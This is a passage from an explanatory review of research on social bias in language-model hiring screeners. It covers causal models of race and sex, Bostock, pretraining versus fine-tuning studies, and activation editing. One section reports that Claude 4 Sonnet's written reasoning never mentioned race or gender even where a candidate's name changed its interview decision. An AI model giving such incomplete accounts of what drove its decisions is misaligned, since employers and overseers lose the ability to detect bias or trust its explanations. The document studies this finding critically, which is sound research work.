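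Even with a consistent pair of models, a researcher still has to choose which people to compare. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés and in identical skirts. In an ordinary causal model, keeping the clothes the same implies that dress is not part of gender, which is hard to believe. With causal abstraction, a researcher can accept that dress is part of gender and still choose to compare two applicants in skirts, because men who wear skirts deserve fair treatment too.

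Hu and Kohler-Hausmann prefer to ask how the meaning of a category would change if its parts were different. Mossé and colleagues reply that this question is causal too. They give the example of Oona, a child whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones*. We can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different expectations of children. Similarly, a rejected applicant might have succeeded as a member of another race, or in a society where race meant something else.

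### But-for causation in employment law

American law prohibits employers from treating people worse "because of" race or sex. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court interpreted these words as a test of but-for causation, under which a person's sex is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

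The case shows how hard it is to define a change in sex alone. An employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority reasoned that the employer would not have fired a woman who was attracted to men, so the man lost his job because of his sex. The dissenting justices replied that the employer would also have fired a woman who was attracted to women. Each side could say that it had changed only the employee's sex, because the majority kept the sex of his partners the same and the dissenters kept his homosexuality the same.

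But-for causation is not the only test, because the statute also prohibits decisions in which race or sex was a "motivating factor", even if other factors contributed. Phenomenal World also notes that legal scholars do not consider Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, which Pearl cites in support of the direct effect, especially influential.

With screening software, a plaintiff could apply the but-for test almost literally by resubmitting their own application with one change. If a different name turns a rejection into a pass, that is strong evidence. But suppose the screener ignores names and marks down applications containing the word "women's", as Amazon's models reportedly did. The employer could argue that changing the applicant's sex means changing only the name, which has no effect. The plaintiff could answer that belonging to a women's chess club is part of applying as a woman. Rerunning the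 software cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about what to change before rerunning it.

The disagreement also affects the line between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Kohler-Hausmann argues that if some features correlated with race are part of race, courts cannot draw this line by separating what race causes from what merely correlates with it. The line would matter more if courts followed the Office of Legal Counsel and made impact claims harder to bring. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, warn that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, so these researchers' studies could determine whether a claim succeeds in court.

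### Which experiments the objection affects

Methods that divide a gap among causal paths are among the most exposed to this objection, because they put race or sex in the same diagram as education, neighbourhood and choice of department. The second part of Phenomenal World (2019) raises the same objection to path-specific fairness, which still changes a person's race at the top of the diagram and traces the effects. Counterfactual fairness is at least as exposed, since it depends on what would have happened to one person if their race, and everything that follows from it, had been different.

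The calculations in these methods can be used without the causal claim. Anyone can calculate from the invented university's records that women's overall admission rate would be 10 points higher if each department admitted women at the rate it admits men. The objection applies when an analyst calls those 10 points the effect of sex alone, or predicts that they would remain if women and men began to choose the same departments.

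This objection is weaker against paired tests, because the researcher does change the input, and the doubt is about whether a name can stand for a race. The objection is also weaker against activation patching, because replacing some of a model's activations has a definite effect on the output, even if "gender" is a poor label for what the researcher replaced.

Audits of outcomes do not require imagining a person as another race, although somebody still has to decide who belongs to each group. Experiments on training are also less exposed to the objection, because the researcher changes a set of documents or a target. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, changed the target from cost to flare-ups of chronic conditions, and did not have to imagine any patient as another race. Swapping pronouns in the training text comes close to the question that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann prefer, since it changes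 what a model learns to associate with "she".

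## Whether bias enters in pretraining, later training or use

A developer who wants to remove a screener's bias has to decide whether to change its pretraining, its later training or how it is used. Many researchers think that language models learn stereotypes from web text in pretraining, and that every product built on a model inherits them. If they are right, an employer who fine-tunes a model can do little about its bias. Others attribute the bias to task-specific data or to what the model encounters in use, which the employer can control.

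### Changing the model before fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the first view, which they call the bias transfer hypothesis. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with 125 million parameters, for two tasks. In one, it read online biographies with the pronouns removed and chose each person's occupation from a list of 28. In the other, it had to identify toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The datasets contained more than 400,000 biographies and nearly 130,000 comments.

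They measured bias before and after fine-tuning. Before, they compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "She is a nurse", and checked how negative the model's suggestions were when it completed sentences about groups such as Muslims or gay people. Afterwards, they looked at the model's mistakes. For the biographies they calculated:

True-positive ratio = share of "she" biographies classified correctly ÷ share of "he" biographies classified correctly

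The model recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography had used "he" as when it had used "she", a she-to-he ratio of about 0.77. For the comments, the researchers measured how often the model flagged harmless mentions of each group.

Occupations and groups with more bias before fine-tuning tended to have more afterwards, as the bias transfer hypothesis predicts. The correlation was 0.43 for biographies and 0.59 for comments. Steed and colleagues then altered the model before fine-tuning it. They replaced its pretrained parameters with random ones, added noise to its word embeddings, or used SentDebias, which finds the directions in the embeddings that carry gender and subtracts them. The table shows how closely the bias after fine-tuning then correlated with the bias of the unaltered model, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

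| Change before fine-tuning | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| SentDebias at 50 times its normal strength | 0.96 | Not tested |

A model with no pretraining made almost the same pattern of mistakes across occupations as pretrained RoBERTa. This is strong evidence that RoBERTa could learn the pattern from the biographies alone.

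The correlations compare patterns of bias regardless of size, so the correlation would still be 1 if a change halved the gap in every occupation. In the comments task, noise or the lack of pretraining reduced the typical bias slightly, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink. The model without pretraining was also much less accurate at that task (67.4% compared with 94.3%).

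### Why rebalancing failed

Steed and colleagues explain the original correlations by a confounder. The same culture shapes the web text in pretraining and the biographies in fine-tuning, so a model can find nurses described as women in both. To check, they fitted a regression:

log(true-positive ratio) = b₀ + b₁ × (bias before fine-tuning) + b₂ × (share of "she" biographies) + adjustments for sentence template and model version

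For the unaltered model, b₁ was 0.043 when the researchers left out the share of "she" biographies and −0.068 when they included it. So among occupations with similar shares of "she" biographies, a stronger association with "she" before fine-tuning no longer went with a higher true-positive ratio. Across all versions of the pretrained model, b₂ was 0.633, which means that a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of "she" biographies went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio (e^0.0633 ≈ 1.065).

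If 15% of the surgeons' biographies used "she", balancing them would raise the share by 35 points. The regression would then predict a ratio 1.25 times as high, or 0.96 instead of 0.77, which would almost close the gap for surgeons. But balancing the data may not have the effect that the regression predicts.

For each occupation, Steed and colleagues removed biographies with the more common pronoun until both pronouns were equally common, then fine-tuned the model again. The model's bias hardly changed, and its correlation with the bias from the original data was 0.94.

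The prediction failed because the regression compares different occupations. Nursing and surgery differ in their share of women, but also in how people write about them, and the wording may cause the mistakes. Removing men's biographies changes the share without changing the wording of the biographies that remain. The coefficient of 0.633 correctly describes how the occupations differ, but not the effect of changing the share of women in one of them.

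A small or negative b₁ would also be weak evidence against the bias transfer hypothesis on its own, particularly because the 6,020 observations in the pooled regression come from only 28 occupations. The experiments on the pretrained model are better evidence.

### When either source is enough

Steed and colleagues also removed every comment that mentioned one of the groups from the fine-tuning data, with and without pretraining. The table again gives the correlation with the bias of the ordinary model.

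| | All comments | No comments that mention the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Removing one source left much of the pattern in place, and removing both eliminated it. RoBERTa fine-tuned without the word "gay" still classified the word on its own as toxic. It seems to have learned from pretraining that people use the word as an insult, and the fine-tuning did not correct this. A model without pretraining could learn the same thing from a small number of comments.

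A researcher who removed only the pretraining or only the comments might attribute the bias entirely to the one that remained. Steed and colleagues advise developers to concentrate on the fine-tuning data, but their results for this task suggest that developers would have to deal with pretraining as well.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success reducing bias before the final round of training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech in two rounds, one on each half of a dataset. In the first round, they penalised the model whenever removing a group's name had a large effect on its answer. In the second, they trained it normally. They then added up the differences between each group's false alarm rate and the overall rate. On 77,000 test sentences made from templates, the total was 10.0, compared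 with 17.7 for a model trained normally in both rounds.

Some of the benefit therefore survived further training. A model trained for only one round, with the penalty, did better still, at 4.8. Jin and colleagues' first round also closely resembled the final task, and it changed the whole text-processing part of the model. SentDebias removes only certain directions from the embeddings, and fine-tuning may rebuild the same associations from other words.

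### Adapting a model with a prompt

Many companies now adapt a language model by writing a prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), a study from Apple, compares models' underlying biases with their biases on prompted tasks. The correlations were at least 0.94 for gender in working out whom a pronoun referred to, and at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion in answering questions. None of the prompts meant to reduce bias did so consistently across models, tasks and groups.

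A prompt plausibly overwrites less of what a model learned in pretraining than fine-tuning on 400,000 biographies does. But *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), which also reports a strong correlation, wrongly lists Steed and colleagues among researchers who found no correlation after fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues did find a correlation, but they found little change in the final bias when they altered the pretrained model. A comparable test of prompting would change the bias of a pretrained model, give the old and new versions the same prompts, and compare their answers.

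### When stereotypes appear during training

Researchers can also follow one model through its training. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compares gender associations in the pretraining text of OLMo 7B with the outputs of the base model and two post-trained versions. All three share the same pretraining, so any consistent difference between them must come from later training.

Yahia and colleagues did this on a much larger scale, with more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from several families of open models, including OLMo 2 and Pythia. They used CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, StereoSet. In one pair of sentences, Italy is full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favours the stereotyped sentence, after an adjustment for length.

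In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the score rose most steeply in the first 6.82% of pretraining. It then stayed roughly level, and post-training changed it little. That early period still covered about 273 billion of the 4 trillion pretraining tokens, nearly as many as in a Pythia model's entire training.

The rise in the score during training is more informative than its level. In a separate run of the same model's early training, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before any training to 58% after 20,000 steps. On the pairs about religion, it rose from 21% to 41%. An untrained model has no stereotypes, so the 21% must come from something else, such as the length or spelling of the words. A score of 50% is therefore not neutral for every type of bias, and the 41% does not show that the model rejects religious stereotypes.

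Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes along with all the other patterns of words in its text. To test this, they counted how often the words in each pair occurred within 40 words of the group's name in a sample of the pretraining text:

Association gap = log₂[(times the stereotyped word is near the group ÷ times the other word is) ÷ (how common the stereotyped word is overall ÷ how common the other word is)]

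For example, suppose "lazy" occurs near "Italy" 40 times and "diligent" 10 times, a ratio of 4. If "lazy" is twice as common as "diligent" in the whole sample, the gap is log₂(4 ÷ 2), or 1. This means the ratio of "lazy" to "diligent" is twice as high near "Italy" as in the whole sample.

The model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly for pairs with a larger association gap. This correlation appeared within the first 2,000 steps, lasted through post-training, and remained after the researchers adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. It doesn't establish that the association causes the preference. Writers who think Italians are lazy will express the idea in many ways, and the model could instead learn it from phrases that contain neither "Italy" nor "lazy". The experiments that swapped pronouns in pretraining text are stronger evidence that patterns in the text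 cause bias, although only for gender.

The evidence on timing is also observational. Across the checkpoints of OLMo 2, the bias score had a correlation of 0.90 with the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage. Any two measures that rise during training will be correlated, whether or not one depends on the other.

### Seeds and mixtures of text

Yahia and colleagues could draw causal conclusions from two other sets of models, because the people who trained them had changed one thing at a time. One set was the ten 410-million-parameter models whose scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points between seeds, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

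That part of the test has only 72 pairs, so 19.44 points is a difference of 14 pairs. If every model had an independent 57% chance of preferring the stereotyped sentence in each pair, the scores would have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and the actual figure was 5.9. The seed may therefore change a model's answers to particular pairs without making it more or less biased about appearance in general. On all 1,677 pairs, the scores varied by only 3.94 points.

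Another 25 models, with 1 billion parameters each, differed in their pretraining text. Five of them used different mixtures of two collections, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline:

| Share of text from DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet bias score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

The score does not rise or fall steadily with the share of DCLM-Baseline, and Yahia and colleagues conclude that mixing has a non-monotonic effect. But they tested only one training run for each mixture, and each score has a margin of error of about 2.1 points, so the peak at 75% could easily be due to chance.

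Overall, the choice of text mattered only slightly more than the choice of seed. The standard deviation of the StereoSet scores was 1.14 points across the 25 recipes and 0.84 across the ten seeds. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ in size. The gender scores on CrowS-Pairs were an exception, varying about twice as much across recipes as across seeds.

In one recipe, the developers kept only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a quality filter rated highest, and the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.15% to 52.00%. Judging by the variation between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a fall of 7.15 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The StereoSet score fell by only 2 points. The filter changed the topics, style and sources of the text at once, so the experiment does not show which of these mattered.

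### Moving activations between base and post-trained models

Yahia and colleagues patched activations between versions of the same model to find out whether post-training changes how a model represents stereotypes. They used base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the group's name, such as "Italy", then restored one layer's activations and measured how much of the preference for the stereotyped sentence returned.

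In the base version of OLMo 2, for example, restoring the first layer's activations for the name recovered 70% of the lost preference for gender stereotypes. The researchers repeated the test with activations from the other version of the model. At the first layer, this swap changed the recovered share by at most 2.4 percentage points in any of the three model families.

This is a real intervention, and it shows that the two versions represent the names in compatible ways, but it may not reveal much about bias. Post-training barely changed the direction of the models' weights (the median cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.987 to 0.9999), so most activations would probably be interchangeable. The same method could be tested on a behaviour that post-training is known to change, such as refusing dangerous requests. If the patches worked equally well there, their success would be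 weak evidence that post-training had left a behaviour unchanged.

Preferences for stereotypes about professions strengthened by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5. They weakened by 8.9% in Llama 3.2, but that change was within the margin of error.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining. Their results show that the usual post-training leaves these preferences mostly intact, but they did not test post-training designed to remove them. They also measured the probabilities that models assign to sentences, but a post-trained assistant could assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence without judging an applicant by the stereotype. They tried a question-answering test as well. One item mentions a janitor and a scientist and asks who failed classes at school, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The smaller OLMo 2 models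 tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question, so their scores were unreliable.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

If pretraining determines a model's biases, two models should keep their differences after they exchange fine-tuning data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned each model separately on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds.

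The researchers tested 32 cognitive biases, only a few of them social. An example is the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Each score ran from −1 to 1 and compared the model's answers to two versions of a question, one neutral and one written to trigger the bias. The 32 scores together gave each model a profile, and the researchers measured the distances between profiles:

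| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer to each other than to the other models, compared with about 4% for models with the same fine-tuning data. Pretraining mattered more, but the groups still overlapped a good deal.

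To save compute, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. This could have made pretraining look more important than it is, but they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned. The experiment still cannot show that pretraining text alone caused the difference between OLMo and T5, because the two models also differ in size and architecture.

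Fine-tuning had a large effect too. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. On one test of it, both models scored close to zero before fine-tuning, so an audit of only the base models would have found almost no bias. After fine-tuning on the data originally used for each model, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most versions of each model were still biased in the same direction. Fine-tuning brought the bias out, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction.

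### Biases formed in use

A model can also form a preference about a group it has never read about. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues had language models play a hiring game that psychologists designed for people. The model recommends applicants for jobs in an invented town, Toma City, whose residents come from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it sees a job opening and one applicant from each group, chooses an applicant, and learns whether that person was a good fit. Each good fit earns a point.

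In the main version, every applicant, whatever their group, had a 90% chance of success in every job. The models still steered different groups into different kinds of job, and did so more than human players. Newer and larger models tended to do this more. Yildirim (2026) reported in Gizmodo (*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*) that the researchers tested 15 models and that OpenAI's o3 separated the groups most sharply.

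Wu and colleagues think the models explore too little. For example, a recommender might keep choosing the same group for a type of job until someone fails, then switch to another. The game has four types of job, so each comes up about ten times. If the chance of success is 90%, the probability that one group gets all ten openings is 0.9⁹, or 39%. The recommender then gets no evidence that the other groups would have done just as well. If the chance of success is 10%, the probability is one in a billion, because early failures make the recommender try other groups.

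The models' behaviour fits this explanation. When Wu and colleagues lowered the chance of success to 10%, GPT-4o spread the groups almost as evenly as random choice would. But when they gave each job a more realistic chance of success, from 6% to 87%, the model separated the groups again.

The models might have associated the names with real groups. The researchers checked for this in a related game about resettling refugees, where the groups were small Siberian and Caucasian peoples. They looked at whether each group went to the same places in every run. The assignments varied between runs, which suggests that early luck mattered more than the names.

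In the resettlement game, the models relied less on ethnicity when they also knew each person's age and education. Knowing hair colour and tattoo shape helped less. In the hiring game, asking the models to be fair had a limited effect, but a bonus for variety worked very well. The bonus was 1 point for the first person from a group in a type of job, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Its success mainly shows that the models follow incentives, since it directly rewarded the result the researchers wanted. Wu and colleagues also warn that the bonus could lower the number of successful hires if the groups really differed, for example in education.

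A model could not have learned to prefer the Tufa as doctors from any text about them, so the content of the bias must come from the game. The habit of generalising from one applicant to a whole group must come from training, but the experiment does not show which stage. To find out whether ethnicity matters, a researcher could replace the four groups with ticket colours. If the models then spread the jobs more evenly, they have probably learned to treat ethnicity as a guide to ability.

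A screener that scores each résumé separately has no data on what happened to earlier applicants, so it cannot form a bias this way. The risk applies to an AI agent that keeps a record of past hires and uses it to choose the next one.

### Testing the stages together

These results are easier to reconcile if later information overrides earlier bias only when it concerns the same groups and the same decision. RoBERTa was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies, enough to learn who gets called a surgeon without help from pretraining. Ordinary post-training contains little about whether Italians are lazy, so the preference survives. In the hiring game, the models' only information about the Tufa was the feedback. This account is plausible, but it does not explain why balancing the biographies did so little, and none of the experiments varied only the amount of relevant information.

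The studies also disagree about post-training. Gao and colleagues concluded that it turned a preference for men into a preference for women, whereas Yahia and colleagues found that it left stereotypes mostly unchanged. Both could be right, because Gao and colleagues measured hiring decisions and Yahia and colleagues the probability of sentences. A researcher could check this without training a model, by running Gao and colleagues' paired profiles on the published checkpoints of OLMo 2. If the hiring gap changed at a particular stage of post-training while the sentence scores stayed the same, the two measures would be tracking different things.

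To settle how the stages combine, researchers would have to edit the pretraining text and the post-training data separately and together, using the same architecture throughout. They could then measure the hiring gap in all four versions. Suppose the results, in percentage points, were:

| | Original post-training data | Edited post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining text | 10 | 9 |
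| Edited pretraining text | 8 | 0 |

Editing only the pretraining text would close 2 points of the 10-point gap, and editing only the post-training data would close 1. If the effects added up, doing both would leave a gap of 7 points. If doing both instead left no gap, either source could sustain most of the bias alone, as in the experiment with Wikipedia comments, and developers would have to change both.

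With ten seeds for each version of the pretraining text, the researchers would need 20 pretraining runs, and could post-train each resulting model twice. If they used models with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens per run, as in the comparison of 25 recipes, the runs would total 2 trillion tokens, half of what the smallest OLMo 2 model was pretrained on. The main difficulty is that models this small may be too poor at judging résumés for their hiring gaps to mean much, and larger ones would need far more compute.

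## Whether internal findings carry over to realistic decisions

Vig and colleagues traced the link between "nurse" and "she" through GPT-2 using very short sentences. A hiring prompt contains a whole résumé, a job description and a set of instructions, so a component that matters in a short sentence may not matter there. Two studies examined the internals of models judging applicants and got different results. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that an edit that reduced racial bias could fail when they presented the same kind of application differently. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that an edit based on one artificial dataset greatly reduced the gaps between groups in every hiring prompt they tested.

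### Searching for a race subspace

Nguyen and Tan gave two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, fictional university and job applications. Each university application contained a name, a grade average, and the numbers of student clubs and recommendation letters. The model answered yes or no. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names.

To measure bias, the researchers compared the decisions on the same qualifications under an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name, counting yes as 1 and no as 0:

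Bias score = 100 × average standard deviation of the four decisions

A profile scores 0 if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's average of 13.54 in admissions therefore means the name changed the decision for about 27% to 31% of profiles. Some of those changes may come from the individual names rather than race.

Activation patching usually replaces all of a component's activations, but information about race may be spread over many activations that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks for a subspace, which is a set of directions that each combine many activations. Nguyen and Tan used it as follows:

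1. Choose two applications with different names and qualifications. In one example, the target is from Scott, with a grade average of 3.46, and the source is from Deandre, with 1.61.
2. Put the source's name on the target's application and record the decision. Scott's yes becomes a no.
3. Run the two original applications. Replace the part of the target's activations that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of the source's.
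4. Adjust the subspace until the decisions in step 3 match those in step 2 as often as possible.

The formula for step 3 is:

H(t)′ = P⊥H(t) + P H(s)

H(t) and H(s) are the activations for the target and the source, P keeps the part inside the subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest. Suppose there are only two activations and the subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). If the target's activations are (5, 0), their value along this direction is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. If the source's value is 8, the difference is 5, so the patch adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and the result is (8, 4). For Gemma, the researchers used a subspace of 500 dimensions out of 2,048.

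Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the patched decision matches the decision the model makes when the name is changed. The researchers balanced the test so that guessing would score about 50%. Gemma reached 85% in admissions and 84% in hiring, while LLaMA reached about 74% at best. The two applications in each pair had different qualifications, so a patch that copied the source's decision would not have scored well.

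These are good results, but the method can select any subspace that reproduces the effect of a name. The subspace could represent social class, or how much a name helps an applicant, as well as race. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that the accuracy measure assumes different variables occupy separate activations, which may not be true of real models.

### Where the subspace stopped working

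Nguyen and Tan then tried to reduce the bias, either by giving every applicant the average value in the race subspace or by removing the subspace entirely. The table shows Gemma's bias scores, with the change in the overall acceptance rate in brackets.

| Edit | Admissions | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 8.55 |
| Average the race subspace | 5.75 (+5 points) | 5.31 (+2 points) |
| Remove the race subspace | 2.60 (+8 points) | 0 (−64 points) |
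| Remove a random subspace | 0 (−55 points) | 0 (−64 points) |
| Average all activations in the layer | 11.94 (−1 point) | 29.30 (−24 points) |

Averaging the race subspace lowered the bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. The scores of 0 don't show that the model was unbiased, because it rejected every applicant. Asking Gemma not to discriminate raised its hiring score to 20.34, and several other wordings of the instruction also made it reject everyone.

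Removing a random subspace is a poor comparison for averaging, because removal is a more drastic edit. A closer comparison would be averaging a random 500-dimensional subspace, which Nguyen and Tan do not report.

The edit also failed badly on LLaMA's hiring decisions. Before the averaging, LLaMA accepted 83% of Asian applicants and 50% of White ones. Afterwards, it accepted about 20% of Asian applicants and 85% of White ones. If the edit had only removed information about race, the gap should have shrunk rather than reversed.

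The researchers tested whether the subspace they had found for admissions worked on other tasks in Gemma. In hiring, averaging it lowered the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. But removing a random subspace lowered the score to 3.95 and had a similar effect on acceptance, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with race. When the application was a bulleted list instead of a sentence, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. A subspace found with lists did work on sentences, lowering the score from 10.94 to 6.44.

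Nguyen and Tan conclude that models may represent race differently after even a slight change to the task. But the change of format was somewhat larger than that. The prompt with sentences included an instruction for Gemma to be very selective and gave an acceptance rate of 1%, while the prompt with lists gave a rate of 20%. The failure to carry over could come from the instructions, the layout or both.

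### Adding an employer to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés for IT jobs and changed the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In simple prompts, the gaps between groups were mostly close to zero. They then added details about an employer, such as Meta's description of its own culture, and in some tests told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

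Interview rates again differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. With the Meta details and a plain yes-or-no answer, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) selected Black candidates for interview about 7 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates.

Part of the reason may be that the added details made the models stricter. Gemma-2 27B accepted 95% of candidates in the simple prompts, which left little room for a gap. Among the four open models, the two that accepted about 80% of candidates with the Meta details had racial gaps of 2 and 4 points, and the two that accepted 40% to 54% had gaps of 10 and 12. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o accepted only about 75% of candidates in the simple prompts, which left room for a gap, and its gap was still only about 1 point.

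### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Concept erasure means removing information about something, such as race, from a model's activations. The simplest version sets the value along a race direction to zero. This severely damaged the Gemma-3 models, perhaps because zero was far from the values they normally produce. Karvonen and Marks instead used affine concept editing, which moves every applicant to the midpoint between two groups:

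1. Run the model on an artificial set of decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. At each layer, average the activations separately for each group, for example White and Black people. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by the standard deviation of that activation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint, b, of the two groups' average values along u.
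4. When the model reads a résumé, move the activations v to that midpoint, at every layer and every token:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u is the value of v along the direction u. Suppose r₁ is (5, 5) and r₂ is (2, 1), and both activations vary equally, so step 2 does not change the direction of the difference. The difference is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The groups' average values along u are 7 and 2, and b is 4.5. A résumé with activations (10, 5) has a value of 10 along u, so the edit subtracts 5.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (6.7, 0.6), which has a value of 4.5. The researchers made this edit for race and for gender.

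The table shows the interview rates with the Meta details, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |

The edit also worked with General Motors as the employer and a demand for highly selective hiring. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps were always below 2.5 points, but this is true only of the averages, where gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. With one instruction, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

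The edit had side effects too. Gemma-3 12B's interview rate for Black candidates rose by 8.5 points, although they were already the favoured group. In Mistral, almost the whole gap closed because the model selected fewer Black candidates for interview. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

In another test, the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, while Georgetown and Emory are mostly White. All four open models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, by about 8 points in the two worst cases. The edit reduced the average gaps to about 2 points or less, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction. This is their best evidence that the direction represents something about race and not just about names.

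### What the written reasoning left out

Employers may not be able to detect a model's bias by reading its explanations for its decisions. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of three commercial models for mentions of race or gender, and also had GPT-4o review them. They found none, even in tests where the gaps between groups were statistically significant.

They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which is trained in step-by-step reasoning, in a test where it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's name and pronouns changed the model's decision, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. For one of these résumés, the explanations under both names noted that the candidate's experience was mostly military and that the résumé was badly presented. The model judged the skills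 transferable and recommended an interview for Tamika Williams, but gave the same weaknesses as reasons to reject Todd Baker.

Either explanation would look reasonable on its own. Chance may have changed some of the 63 decisions, but it would not favour the same groups so consistently. So an explanation that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race had no effect. Karvonen and Marks think written reasoning may be more informative on hard problems, where a model needs the steps to find the answer.

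Asking for an explanation changed the decisions. With the Meta details, the racial gaps in the commercial models shrank to 0–4 points, but grew to 5–8 points when the prompt also required highly selective hiring.

### Why the gaps ran in opposite directions

Nguyen and Tan found that Gemma preferred White applicants to Black ones, while Karvonen and Marks found the opposite in every model that showed a clear gap. The models differed in size and age, and their post-training may also have differed. Nguyen and Tan described applicants with a few invented numbers, while Karvonen and Marks used real résumés. Karvonen and Marks also warned against discrimination in every prompt, but Nguyen and Tan's main prompts did not mention it.

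A warning might make a model favour groups that usually face discrimination. Karvonen and Marks tested a related idea by deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description, but the gaps hardly changed. They did not run the realistic prompts without the warnings, so the warnings remain a possible cause of the gaps.

Nguyen and Tan found that the direction of bias can reverse within a single model. When the application stated the applicant's race as well as the qualifications, Gemma accepted 19% of White applicants and 57% of Black applicants. When only names indicated race, White applicants had done best. Gemma may respond differently to a stated race than to a name, perhaps because of what it learned in post-training.

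The researchers had also looked for prompts in which the models showed bias, because they wanted to study its mechanism, so their results are poor evidence of how common or large such gaps are. To explain the difference between the studies, someone would have to run the same models on both kinds of application, with and without a warning.

### Whether the direction carried the bias

An edit may close a gap without removing its cause. It could make the model less sensitive to everything on the résumé, or create a new effect that offsets the old one. Suppose a model has a racial gap of 10 points. The table shows what further tests would find if the race direction carries the bias, and what they would find if the edit only makes the model less sensitive overall.

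| Test | Direction carries the bias | Model becomes less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Move everyone to the midpoint | Gap near 0 | Gap near 0 |
| Make an edit of equal size along random directions | Gap near 10 | Gap near 0 |
| Give each group the other's value | Gap reverses | Gap near 0 |
| Compare strong and weak résumés after the edit | Difference remains | Difference shrinks |

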